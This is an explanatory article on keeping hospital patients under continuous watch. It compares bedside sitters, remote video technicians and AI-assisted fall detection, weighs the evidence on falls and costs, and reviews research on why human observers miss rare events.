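# What hospital sitters and video monitoring show about handing vigilance to AI

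## How hospitals keep a patient under continuous watch

Continuous observation means keeping a patient in view the whole time, because staff think the patient could come to harm within minutes if left alone. For a long time this meant putting a person in the room. Since about 2013, many American hospitals have instead had someone watch patients on screens elsewhere in the building, and some now use software that analyses the images and calls a nurse when a patient seems to be getting up. Hospitals kept counting falls throughout this gradual shift, so their records provide evidence, of uneven quality, about what happens when people hand vigilance to AI.

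### Who needs watching

*A Tale of Two Falls* (Jackson and Satake, 2024) describes an 81-year-old woman with dementia who lived independently and took a blood thinner. An ambulance brought her to an emergency department after she fell at home. She was alert and oriented at first, but a clinician who came in to explain the care plan found her on the floor, confused. The clinician suggested remote video observation or a belt restraint. Staff put a belt on her, but nobody wrote an order for it, and the ward nurse who received her could find no reason for it in her record. She seemed alert and cooperative, so the nurse took the belt off and moved her into bed. Twenty minutes later there was a thud, and she was face down on the floor. A scan showed new bleeding between her skull and her brain.

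Jackson and Satake note that the staff had not considered gentler options, such as a bed alarm or a sitter. A sitter is a staff member who stays with one patient and watches them continuously. Many hospitals call this one-to-one observation.

Patients come to harm in other ways too. Another case on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, concerns a confused woman who tried to get out of bed just after a procedure. She pulled out her nasal tube and breathing tube, got her leg stuck between the bedrail and the bed, and urgently needed the breathing tube put back. Other patients wander off the ward, and some may try to kill themselves. Suicide risk has separate levels of observation, which have their own difficulties.

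Hospitals used to respond to such behaviour mainly with belts and bed rails. *The use of patient sitters at a Swiss hospital* (Kramer, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how sitters became a common alternative as evidence grew that restraints raise the risk of falls, injury and even death. In the 500-bed hospital studied, 631 of 27,855 inpatients (2.3%) had a sitter for at least four hours during 2018, excluding intensive care. The paper cites similar shares of 2.7% in a Canadian study and 2.2% across Swiss and Austrian hospitals. The median age of the patients with sitters was 78. Some 41% had a diagnosis of delirium, a sudden confusion that illness or surgery can bring on, and 15% had dementia, but nurses recorded disorientation in 87% of those they assessed. Patients seem to get sitters more because of their behaviour than their diagnosis. The hospital had no written policy on sitters,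 and its nurses decided shift by shift who needed one.

### How often patients fall

Hospitals state the fall rate as falls per 1,000 patient-days, where one patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day. In the American figures, a fall is an unplanned descent to the floor, according to *The Box-Cox power transformation on nursing sensitive indicators*, a statistical paper on the main US database of nursing quality.

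Hospitals usually see 3 to 5 falls per 1,000 patient-days, according to PSNet's primer *Falls* (2019, last reviewed in 2024), which also reports that 700,000 to 1 million hospital patients fall each year in the United States. More than a third of hospital falls cause an injury. Newer studies report slightly lower rates. *Nurse Practice Environment, Job Satisfaction, and Turnover and Patient Falls* (Mauricio, Bulger and colleagues, 2025) found a mean of 2.78 on 8,584 American medical and surgical units in 2022 and 2023. The Finnish registry study *Evaluating Nursing Care Quality Through Inpatient Falls* found a rate of 1.88 over about 2.5 million patient-days, though part of the difference may come from how diligently wards report falls. Rates are much higher on psychogeriatric units, at 17 to 67, according to *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026), a review of 25 studies of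 electronic sitters.

At the average US fall rate, a full 30-bed ward has a fall about every 12 days. Someone watching 12 patients at average risk through a 12-hour shift would see one about every 60 shifts. Hospitals choose higher-risk patients for observation, so the real interval is probably shorter, but any one observer still rarely sees a fall.

The safety organisation ECRI analysed 70,000 patient falls, mostly from acute care, and found that about 85% happened during transfers (such as from bed to wheelchair), toileting or walking, according to TechTarget. Observers and software therefore look mainly for unattended bed exits, when a patient leaves the bed with no staff present.

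### Scoring the risk

Nurses commonly start by scoring a patient's fall risk, and the Morse Fall Scale is among the best-known tools. The scoring table in *Time-Varying Hazard of Patient Falls in Hospital* has six items. A fall within the past three months adds 25 points, a second diagnosis 15, and a drip or a line left in a vein 20. Walking with a stick, crutches or a frame adds 15, and holding on to the furniture adds 30. A weak gait adds 10 and an impaired one 20. Forgetting one's own limitations adds 15. The maximum is 125. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the established thresholds of below 25 for low risk, 25 to 44 for moderate and 45 or more for high.

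The 81-year-old woman would score 25 points for having fallen that day, 15 for having several illnesses, 15 for having become confused, and 10 for the weakness she complained of if a nurse judged her gait weak. The total would be 65, not counting any points for a drip.

Some hospitals use a longer list of risk factors to choose patients for video monitoring. UCHealth, a large Colorado health system, uses what it calls an Artificial Intelligence Risk of Injury Model. According to *UCHealth's virtual health center*, the model combines a fall score from the electronic record with bleeding disorders, frequent trips to the toilet, alcohol withdrawal, heavy use of the call light and the nurse's judgement of how impulsive the patient is.

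Hospitals class far more patients as at risk of falling than they can provide sitters for. In Mauricio and colleagues' data, 42.4% of patients were at risk. If only 2 to 3% of patients get a sitter, as in the Swiss and Canadian studies, roughly one at-risk patient in 18 would have someone at the bedside. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different countries and American units differ enormously in how many patients they class as at risk. Cameras can cover more patients than sitters can, but still not all who are at risk. Harerimana and Mchunu cite a rehabilitation hospital that could monitor 15 of its 115 beds at once, and an emergency department whose devices reached 20 to 25% of its high-risk patients. A hospital's coverage is the share of its at-risk patients that it monitors.

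### One sitter, one technician, or software

The oldest arrangement is one sitter for one patient. The sitter may be a nursing assistant, a student, a volunteer or occasionally a nurse. Some sitters help with washing and eating and keep the patient occupied, while others only watch the patient and call the nurse when needed.

Sitters are expensive. Staffing one bedside around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of a little over four full-time people. The Association of Health Care Journalists cites a Tennessee hospital that employed 14 sitters a day at $425,000 a year, a service that insurers typically do not reimburse. That is only about $83 per sitter per day, so the figure probably counts single shifts at low wages. When no sitter is free, the ward may have to pull a nurse or an assistant away from other patients.

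American hospitals had a second reason to look for something cheaper than sitters. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, stopped paying for the extra costs of a fall in hospital, so hospitals had to cover those costs themselves. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, say that this rule, the price of sitters and the shortage of staff led hospitals to adopt remote video monitoring, in which one trained person watches live video of several patients from another room. This monitor technician, also called a telesitter or virtual sitter, can usually talk to the patient through a speaker and set off an urgent alarm. The earliest hospital studies in their review date from 2013, and 23 of the 27 come from the United States.

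There is no agreed limit on how many patients one technician can safely watch. Stephen and colleagues found programmes that assigned each technician between 6 and 15 patients. Harerimana and Mchunu found the same range, with 11 to 15 the most common. UCHealth began with ratios it had learned from other hospitals and gave each technician more patients as it gained experience. By July 2023 it could watch 144 patients at once across its hospitals. Watching twelve patients around the clock takes about 50 full-time staff if each patient has a sitter, but only about four if one technician watches them all. Actual savings are smaller, partly because few patients have a sitter for all 24 hours. In one study that Harerimana and Mchunu reviewed, the new technician shifts offset the sitter shifts saved.

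AI-assisted monitoring adds software that analyses images or sensor data and raises alerts, with or without a technician. It is about as old as remote monitoring. One of the 2013 studies in the review by Stephen and colleagues tested webcams with "virtual bed rails", invisible borders that set off an alert at the nurses' station when the patient crossed them. Current systems analyse the video in more detail. Lee and colleagues describe a Korean cancer ward with fisheye cameras on the ceilings of eight shared rooms, with 38 beds in all. The software represents each patient as a moving stick figure and raises an alert when someone lies or sits on the floor, squats, or bends at the waist. A screen at the nurses' station then enlarges the video of that room, and a nurse decides whether to go.

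That ward has no technician, which is typical. Seven of the 25 studies in Harerimana and Mchunu's review used AI, and in six of them the alerts went straight to staff who already had patients to look after. The exception was an American rehabilitation unit where one observer's dashboard could hold 16 patients, though the average was 9.6. Without a dedicated observer, there is no ratio of patients to observers to report, and the hospital seems to save the observer's wages. But none of the six studies measured how much work the alerts added for nurses, so the actual saving is unknown.

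### Five steps from watching to helping

Under any of these arrangements, five things have to happen before watching does a patient any good:

1. Choose whom to watch.
2. Notice danger.
3. Raise an alert.
4. Reach the patient.
5. Intervene.

A nurse usually takes the first step, and a sitter does the other four alone, so quickly that they hardly seem separate. The sitter, already next to the woman, sees her swing her legs over the side of the bed and steadies her or calls for help while holding her arm.

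Remote video monitoring splits the sequence between two people. The technician sees the woman's legs moving and talks to her through a speaker. If she understands and lies back, nobody has to go to her bedside. If she does not, the technician calls her nurse, who may be halfway through changing another patient's dressing. Because of this weakness, hospitals often decline to use video for patients who cannot follow spoken directions. Stephen and colleagues call this a conundrum, since confused patients are the ones staff expect video to help.

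With AI-assisted monitoring, the software takes the second and third steps. A technician or nurse then has to see the alert, look at the picture and decide whether it is real. After that, somebody has to walk to the room. Escalation means passing a case from the software or a remote observer to a person who can act at the bedside, and every handover takes time and can fail. For the woman with the belt, the process failed even earlier in the sequence. One clinician had picked her out as a patient to watch, but the nurse on the ward never heard about it.

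### Sensitivity, miss rate and positive predictive value

A person or software watching a patient can miss a real event or raise a false alarm. The counts below are invented and represent one month on a ward where software looks for unattended bed exits.

| | Patient left the bed alone | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| No alert | 10 | no count possible | |
| Total | 100 | | |

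Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to a real event, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. The cell for no event and no alert has no number because counting those occasions requires dividing the month into intervals first.

A system can become much less useful even if its sensitivity stays the same. Suppose the same software is used on a ward where patients left their beds alone only 10 times in the month. It detects 9 of those exits and again raises 60 false alerts. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but only 9 of the 69 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of 13%.

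Fall risk scores also produce mostly false alarms, because most patients never fall. *Common Inpatient Fall Risk Assessment Tools*, a comparison from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that the Morse scale has a sensitivity of 88.1% at its high-risk cut-off, and that 57% of patients who do not fall score below that cut-off. If 10 patients in 1,000 fall, the scale flags about 9 of them and about 426 who do not fall, so only about 2% of flagged patients fall. The comparison lists this positive predictive value as 0%, presumably after rounding. Sensitivity varies widely between settings; *Nurses' perspectives on inpatient falls in a large academic hospital*, a South African survey, cites figures from 31% to 98%. Even so, 83% of the nurses surveyed thought the scale useful.

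NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use tools that predict falls. It recommends that hospitals offer a full falls assessment to every inpatient aged 65 or over, and to those aged 50 to 64 with a risk factor, and then address any problems found, such as delirium, poor eyesight or unsuitable shoes. That may well be better care, but it does not help a nurse with three confused patients and one sitter decide who gets the sitter.

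## What bedside sitters and remote human observers achieve against falls

Hospitals have paid for sitters for more than forty years without finding out how many falls they prevent. The physician Paul Shekelle said on the medical podcast GeriPal that sitters were already in use when he started work in 1982. He co-wrote the main review of the evidence, *Sitters as a Patient Safety Strategy to Reduce Hospital Falls* (2020), with Adela Greeley as first author. The review covers 20 studies, none of which assigned patients or wards to sitters at random. Only two compared sitters with usual care, and one found fewer falls while the other did not. The other 18 tested cheaper alternatives, because hospitals assumed that sitters work and wanted to spend less on them.

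Medical Xpress (2020) reported that Greeley and colleagues rated the evidence that sitters reduce falls as very low in certainty. They rated the evidence for video and similar substitutes as moderate, because in eight studies sitter use dropped while falls dropped or stayed the same. This higher rating partly concerns whether falls increased when video replaced sitters. If sitters prevent few falls, replacing them with something else that prevents few falls will not change a hospital's fall rate.

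### Volunteer sitters in Australia

Both comparisons with usual care come from Australia, where volunteers sat with older patients for part of the week. Greeley told Widera that fall rates there were about five times the usual American ones. The Evidence Synthesis Program's *One-to-One Observation*, a report for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes both studies. In Sydney, nurses moved high-risk patients into a four-bed room near their station. Volunteers kept them company from 8 am to 8 pm on weekdays and alerted a nurse if gentle reassurance failed. Falls dropped from 15.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 bed-days, a 44% reduction. Giles, Bolch and colleagues tested a similar approach in two Adelaide hospitals (*Can volunteer companions prevent falls among inpatients?*, 2006). The rate there rose from 14.5 to 15.5, a difference that chance could easily explain.

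The results conflict less than they seem to. Nobody in Adelaide fell while a volunteer was present, but the volunteers covered only eight beds, mostly from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, or 40 of the week's 168 hours. About 20 of the wards' 82 falls happened in those eight beds when no volunteer was there. If falls came evenly around the clock, about six more would have happened during the volunteers' hours. Preventing all six would cut the wards' falls by only 7%, far too little to show up in a four-month comparison. The Sydney volunteers worked 20 more hours a week, and one of them walked the ward looking for patients who had wandered. Giles and colleagues note that Sydney's fall rate climbed in December and January, when the volunteers were away.

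The Adelaide volunteers talked to patients and called nurses, and one wrote about ringing the emergency bell eight times in a day. They were not allowed to catch a falling patient or take anyone to the toilet. A monitor technician can do much of what they did through a speaker and an alarm, provided a nurse is close enough to come.

Patients sometimes fall even with a paid sitter in the room, according to reports described in ECRI's *Do Sitters Make a Difference?* A sitter may still make a fall less harmful. *The use of patient sitters to reduce falls*, an analysis of Pennsylvania hospitals, found that when a sitter was present, a higher percentage of falls were assisted and fewer caused harm. Hospitals with sitter programmes also had fewer harmful falls, particularly if they trained their sitters, set qualifications for them and kept a pool of them. These hospitals probably take other precautions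 against falls too, so sitters may not explain the whole difference.

### What happened when hospitals cut sitter hours

Hospitals that cut back on sitters provide some indirect evidence. One 633-bed American hospital made nurses work through a decision tree before requesting a sitter and had managers review each case every 12 hours. Its sitter hours dropped from 47,218 to 17,208 between matching seven-month periods, according to the Evidence Synthesis Program. It had 199 falls before the change and 197 after. Four other hospitals together saved $1.2 million a year by tightening their criteria and adding low beds, chair alarms and more frequent rounds, and their fall rate did not change. Two units elsewhere cut sitter staffing by 46%, and falls rose slightly, from 3.30 to 3.57 per 1,000 patient-days. The rise was not statistically significant, but the follow-up lasted only 60 days.

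Shekelle told Widera that if sitters had an enormous effect, hospitals could not have removed them this easily. But he did not conclude that sitters are useless, because the case for them is intuitive and two conflicting studies are not enough to overturn it. His inference seems right for an average hour of sitter time. It is weaker for the patients who need watching most, because hospitals presumably cut the sitters whom nurses thought they could spare, and they usually introduced another measure at the same time.

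A randomised trial would settle whether sitters prevent falls, but Greeley doubts that an American hospital could run one. Sitters are now part of usual care, and when staff lose a sitter they compensate, for instance by moving the patient closer to the nurses' station. The trial would then compare having a sitter with getting more attention from ward staff.

### What remote video has achieved

Research on remote video has grown much since Greeley's review. Of the 25 studies in Harerimana and Mchunu's review, 22 reported on falls, and falls decreased in most of those after the hospital introduced monitoring. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 25% to 79%, though the 79% reduction came from an AI system. Only two studies, including the AI study, had a comparison group over the same period.

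The results of four larger studies vary considerably. *Remote Patient Monitoring Improves Patient Falls and Reduces Harm* (Zimbro, Bridges and colleagues, 2023) compared hospitals with and without video. *Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls* (Kalafus, Hrdlicka and colleagues, 2025) studied a Connecticut hospital for patients who need weeks of complex care. Harerimana and Mchunu summarise the other two, a cohort study in Miami and a study of four hospitals by Ergai and colleagues.

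| Study | Where | Falls | Falls with injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbro and colleagues | 2 hospitals with video, 11 without | Down 33.7% | Down 47.4%, not significant |
| Miami cohort | 9,034 high-risk patients at one hospital | From 3.5% to 2.7% of patients | None reported |
| Kalafus and colleagues | One 137-bed hospital | From 17.2 to 12.9 a month | From 29 to 27 in 20 months |
| Ergai and colleagues | 41 units in four hospitals | No change | Down 39% |

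Zimbro and colleagues have the strongest design of the four. Their 13 hospitals belong to one system and recorded about 355,000 patient visits over the two periods. If falls had been declining everywhere, they should also have declined at the 11 hospitals without video. The improvement was also concentrated in high-risk patients, as one would expect if the monitoring caused it. But the two video hospitals were not chosen at random, so something else about them could have changed. The evidence on injuries is much weaker. The p-value was 0.432, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 43% of the time. Zimbro and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the technology "minimized falls and associated harm".

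The Miami hospital added video to its existing sitters. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers put the odds ratio for falling at 0.49, so the odds roughly halved. The raw figures in Al Jabri, Turunen and colleagues (2026), in *Fall Prevention Using the Fall TIPS Toolkit and Video‐Based Monitoring*, give an odds ratio of about 0.77, so more than half of the apparent benefit comes from the adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable if patients in the second period were sicker, but the result depends heavily on how well the statistical model accounted for this.

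Kalafus and colleagues compared falls at a Connecticut hospital in the 20 months before and the 20 months after it introduced video monitoring. One technician watched up to 12 patients, and falls dropped by a quarter. This may be because the hospital watched more patients rather than watching them better. In the earlier period it paid for 28,560 sitter hours, or 1,190 patient-days. The cameras provided 5,875 patient-days, about five times as much.

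The technicians also logged every time they redirected a patient or called for help, and the study counts 6,384 of these occasions as falls avoided. If that count were right, each monitored patient would otherwise have fallen more than once a day on average. The hospital recorded only 86 fewer falls than before, or one for every 74 that technicians thought they had prevented, so most of the patients they stopped probably would not have fallen.

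Ergai and colleagues found that injuries dropped while the fall rate stayed the same, which is puzzling. Perhaps technicians got staff to the room in time to ease patients down, which the hospital would still have recorded as a fall. Neither review gives evidence for this explanation, and the drop may also be partly due to chance.

Of the 25 studies, ten measured injuries, and four of those found a significant reduction. Two of the four describe the same deployments of an automated system, and another comes from an emergency department that changed its alarms, workflow and culture along with its cameras. That leaves the programme reported by Ergai and colleagues as the only human-staffed one with a significant reduction mostly attributable to video. ECRI is more positive, concluding in *Five key takeaways on video based patient monitoring for preventing falls* that person-operated video can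 reduce falls, injuries and costs. The evidence supports the claim about falls reasonably well, but the claim about injuries only weakly.

Al Jabri and colleagues found only one randomised trial of video monitoring. Every patient in it was under electronic surveillance, and the trial tested the effect of adding a staff member who did dedicated rounds, so it did not compare video with no video. The fall rate was 1.02 per 1,000 patient-days with the extra person and 3.05 without. This threefold difference was not statistically significant, so the trial must have recorded very few falls.

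### What before-and-after studies cannot show

Most of these studies compare a hospital's falls before and after it installed cameras. The first difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a hospital has 20 wards, and each averages three falls a month. By chance alone, one or two wards will have six or more in any given month. If managers put cameras on those wards, falls there will probably halve the next month even if the cameras have no effect.

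A longer baseline reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The same ward would average 36 falls a year, but it could easily have 42 in a bad year, and a return to normal would then look like a 14% improvement. This matters because hospitals often install cameras when they are worried about falls. *Improving Patient Safety Through Video Monitoring* (Cournan, Fusco-Gessick and Wright) describes a rehabilitation hospital that installed them because its fall rate had stayed high despite several other measures. The rate then fell 20%, from 6.34 to 5.09 per 1,000 patient-days. *Fall Prevention and Injury Reduction Utilizing Continuous Video Monitoring* (Hogan Quigley, Renz and Bradway, 2022) describes a hospital whose fall rate was already within national standards, and falls there dropped by 14%. The smaller drop at the second hospital fits regression to the mean, but two hospitals are far too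 few to prove that this explains the difference.

Other changes at about the same time are just as hard to rule out as causes. A 245-bed community hospital reported a 54% drop in falls, but besides video it had introduced medication reviews, mobility assessments, hourly rounds, standard alarm settings and a discussion after every fall. Its fall rate may also have been declining already. The Evidence Synthesis Program lists a baseline of 3.21 falls per 1,000 patient-days, apparently for 2013, and then a drop from 2.51 to 1.15. In Connecticut, the pandemic began partway through the period before installation. After installation, only two months had more falls than before, and both coincided with local surges of COVID-19.

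The rehabilitation hospital's figures are also hard to attribute to the cameras alone. On its brain injury unit, falls dropped from 10.26 to 6.87 per 1,000 patient-days, but patients on video fell about as often as patients who were not. Video may have brought the riskiest patients' fall rate down to that of the rest, or something else may have made the whole unit safer. Hallway falls dropped from 20 in 21 months to 3 in 12 months, although the cameras were aimed at beds. Technicians may have stopped patients before they reached the hallway, or staff may have become more careful.

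Cameras can also change how many falls a hospital counts. Giles and colleagues cite an estimate that nobody witnesses as many as 68% of recorded hospital falls. Patients who fall and get themselves back into bed may never mention the fall, so a technician who sees them on the floor can add it to the record. Better counting makes a camera programme look worse than it is. But most studies rely on staff to file incident reports, and staff who are keen for a new programme to succeed may report fewer falls, as Giles and colleagues thought possible in their own study. The results also call for caution because Harerimana and Mchunu found financial ties between the researchers or sponsors and the monitoring company in at least five of the 25 studies.

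Injuries are a better measure in this respect, because staff are unlikely to overlook a broken hip. But injuries are rare. The Connecticut hospital had 29 injurious falls in the 20 months before video. At that rate, it would need about seven years of records from before video and seven from after to have a good chance of detecting a one-third reduction. The lack of significant results for injuries is therefore weak evidence that video fails to prevent them.

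### Sitter hours and costs

The evidence that video reduces the use of sitters is much stronger, though the size of the reduction varies widely. In the Connecticut study, sitter hours dropped 90%, from 1,428 to 140 a month. At a 350-bed hospital in the Evidence Synthesis Program's table, they dropped only 10%, from 1,930 to 1,735.

Hospitals that use video monitoring have to pay technicians to watch the screens. A Connecticut hospital cut sitters from 8.2 full-time posts to 0.8 but added 4.2 technician posts, for a new total of 5.0. One academic medical centre saved 282 sitter shifts but used 1,092 technician shifts, nearly four for each one saved. This may still have been worthwhile, since many of the patients on video would never have had a sitter. Ergai and colleagues' programme, with one technician for every 12 patients, needed 51.6 full-time staff, enough to watch about 147 patients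 around the clock.

Claims of large savings usually depend on what the hospital assumes a fall costs. Kalafus and colleagues report total savings of more than $3.2 million over 20 months, but only $160,234 of that came from spending on sitters, technicians and equipment. The rest comes from multiplying the 86 fewer falls by $35,365, the average cost of a fall in another study. Yet 84 of those 86 were falls without injury, which are presumably much cheaper than average. Other hospitals in the Evidence Synthesis Program's table used very different costs. One valued a prevented fall at $17,500, and another claimed savings of $24,225 for preventing 57 falls, or $425 each.

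Some programmes saved a lot on staff alone. A health system with two university hospitals cut its combined spending on sitters and technicians by an estimated $1.72 million in the second year, while its fall rate stayed the same. It also stopped doctors from routinely ordering sitters and had managers check every day whether each sitter was still needed. These rules might have saved money even without cameras, as such rules did at the hospitals that cut sitters without installing any.

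### Falls among patients nobody was watching

A technician cannot help a patient who has no camera, however closely they watch the others. The rehabilitation hospital had cameras for only 13% of its beds. The emergency department that changed its workflow had two of its hospital's 36 devices, enough for at most a quarter of its high-risk patients. If all its high-risk patients were equally likely to fall, at least three quarters of their falls would happen off camera.

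Low camera coverage also limits what better observers or software can achieve. Suppose 100 high-risk patients are about to fall and 25 have cameras. A technician who notices 90% of the danger signs would catch about 22 or 23 cases, and a perfect technician would catch 25. Doubling the cameras while keeping the imperfect technician's 90% rate would bring the total to 45.

Kalafus and colleagues give the most detailed account of where monitoring failed. They traced all 257 falls that happened after the cameras arrived:

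| Patient's situation at the time of the fall | Falls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never assigned a camera, because the patient did not meet the criteria | 157 | 61% |
| Got a camera only after falling | 43 | 17% |
| In the programme, but outside the room | 20 | 8% |
| Had lost the camera to a patient in greater need | 10 | 4% |
| Technician watching | 27 | 11% |

Kalafus and colleagues suggest that expanding the programme could reduce falls further. The hospital had 12 devices for 137 beds, and a waiting list. But only 10 falls happened after a camera was moved elsewhere, while 157 happened to patients whom the hospital's criteria had excluded from monitoring. More devices would help the excluded patients only if the hospital also relaxed its criteria. Hardware or software errors also ended monitoring for 33 of the 448 patients, in many cases because the system "discharged" people who were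 still in hospital.

A health system with four campuses had the opposite pattern. Of its patients who fell with no staff member helping them, 90% met the criteria for video. Harerimana and Mchunu describe these patients as eligible but unmonitored in their summary table, but only as eligible in their main text. If the table is right, the system was good at recognising who needed watching but had too few cameras or connected them too late. Strict criteria keep the waiting list short, but more of the falls then happen to patients the hospital never considered, whom broad criteria would have put on the waiting list.

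The 27 falls that happened while a technician was watching amount to 4.6 per 1,000 monitored patient-days, compared with about 3.7 for everyone else in the hospital. The monitored patients were at much higher risk to begin with, so the technicians may still have done good work. *Outcomes of Patient-Engaged Video Surveillance on Falls and Other Adverse Events* (2019), which covers 71 hospitals, reports only 1.50 falls per 1,000 days of video, but it has no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the patients. The studies also don't show how often technicians missed a patient getting up. Four of the 25 studies in Harerimana and Mchunu's review measured detection accuracy, and all four were testing AI.

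## Why human observers miss events

The main argument for giving monitor technicians' work to software is that people are bad at watching for long periods. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments and other jobs.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which people spent two hours watching a hand move around a blank clock face in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, which is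 also what a monitor technician's job requires.

Mackworth's curve is an average. A technician who followed it would spend more than 11 hours of a 12-hour shift after its steepest drop, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it closely and that some studies find no decline. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that laboratories largely create the decline by imposing a dull task on people. In one study of people inspecting mammograms, a task in which a miss could be fatal, their ability to spot signs of cancer did not decrease over time.

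Drivers supervising automated cars, however, get worse at noticing critical events, even in realistic tests, and researchers have found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Hospital video seems closer to these jobs than to mammography, because a patient can leave the bed while the technician is looking at someone else, whereas a mammogram stays still until the reader has finished. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that people do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace.

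Observers may miss more events over time because they become less able to see them or more reluctant to report them. Recent studies in the review point more to reluctance and brief lapses of attention than to a loss of perceptual ability. A reluctant technician might notice a patient's legs moving but wait to see whether the patient settles. Sharper cameras would not help with that, but a clear rule about when to speak to the patient might.

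### Boredom or exhaustion

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. On one view, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. Vigilance does decline faster when tasks are more demanding, and more so when people are short of sleep. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy declined more when people had to use spatial memory. A technician does something similar when remembering which of 12 patients was restless ten minutes ago.

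The opposing view is that watching is too easy, so people get bored and their minds wander. In some experiments, people did worse with one simple vigilance task than with two tasks at once. People also report more unrelated thoughts the longer they watch, and they improve when the task becomes more varied.

Giving technicians fewer patients to watch should help if they are exhausted, but could make things worse if they are bored. In one experiment, vigilance declined markedly when the mental load was low or high, but not when it was intermediate. That would reconcile the two views, but researchers have not always been able to replicate it. According to newer theories, people gradually direct their mental resources elsewhere, rather than running out of them, as the dull task seems less worth the effort. Rest periods at least partly restore vigilance under any of these theories, while rewards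 have improved it only briefly.

### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss more targets when they are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. In the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect also occurs with moving displays and road hazards, so it probably applies to live video.

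Researchers initially proposed that people who rarely find a target become biased towards answering "absent". Eye-tracking studies later showed that searchers often never look directly at the rare target, and sometimes look straight at it but still dismiss it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested whether inattention explains these failures. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group, although Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some effect of its own.

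This result is less secure because the group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T, but not clearly more on displays without one. Participants could not know in advance whether a T would appear, so their attention beforehand should have been the same. Perhaps finding a T made people more likely to say that they had been concentrating. If so, some of the reported mind wandering would be a result of missing the target, not a cause of it.

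The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Searchers found more rare targets with only one remedy, which gave them short bursts of searches with common targets and told them whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. A hospital could try something similar with staged bed exits, but the extra detections might come with unnecessary calls to nurses.

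How far this applies to technicians depends on how often their patients do something risky. Falls are very rare, but technicians respond to the movements that come before them. In the study by Kalafus and colleagues, Connecticut technicians intervened slightly more than once a day per patient. A technician watching 12 patients would therefore intervene six or seven times in a 12-hour shift, or about once every two hours. On the brain injury unit studied by Cournan and colleagues, technicians averaged 95 interventions a shift, or about one every eight minutes if the shift lasted 12 hours. Neither figure includes events the technicians missed. The low-prevalence effect is probably a bigger problem in Connecticut, while technicians on the brain injury unit are more likely to be overloaded.

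### How many patients one person can watch

The best experiment on patient load is a randomised trial of heart monitoring, *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015). Noa Segall's team had 42 technicians and nurses monitor 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. Most of the signals were recordings from real patients. Participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would at work. At some point one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes, and the researchers timed how long the participant took to report it.

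Response times increased with the number of patients. Participants watching 48 patients missed the 20-second response goal significantly more often than any other group. With eight or nine people per group, the trial could easily have missed smaller differences between the lower loads, so it does not show that 40 patients is safe. Workloads in real hospitals can go well beyond the range it tested. According to Veeva's *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, a trial registration, one person may watch between 16 and 72 heart patients.

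These numbers do not carry over to video. A heart monitor sounds an alarm when it detects an abnormal rhythm, but a technician watching ordinary video has to notice movement unaided, which may be why hospitals assign each technician 6 to 15 patients rather than 40. There seems to be no comparable trial for video.

Video technicians in the Connecticut study responded in 3.49 seconds on average, with a range from 0.10 to 28.77, according to Harerimana and Mchunu. That average includes only the events that a technician responded to. If a technician responds to nine patients in under three seconds each and never sees the tenth, the average is still under three seconds.

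Helping one patient also takes attention away from the others. If each of those 95 interventions on the brain injury unit took a minute, the technician would spend more than an hour and a half of the shift focused on individual patients. Stephen and colleagues describe programmes that limit this problem by moving patients from video to a sitter if they consistently need more than three verbal redirections or staff alarms within 30 minutes. Technicians also differ in how readily they call for help. Nurses in one study complained of "hypervigilant" technicians who raised alerts constantly. In another survey, 40% of 55 nurses were dissatisfied with how technicians communicated, though it is unclear whether those technicians called too much or too little.

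Experience may help less than expected. In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (2022), Segall, Joines and colleagues simulated heart emergencies on six units in three hospitals and found that experience did not affect response times. They warn that they could not fully separate the factors they studied from other differences between the units.

### Shifts and breaks

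PSNet warns that watching many heart monitors at once can be mesmerising and tiring. It is less clear how long a video technician can work before needing a break.

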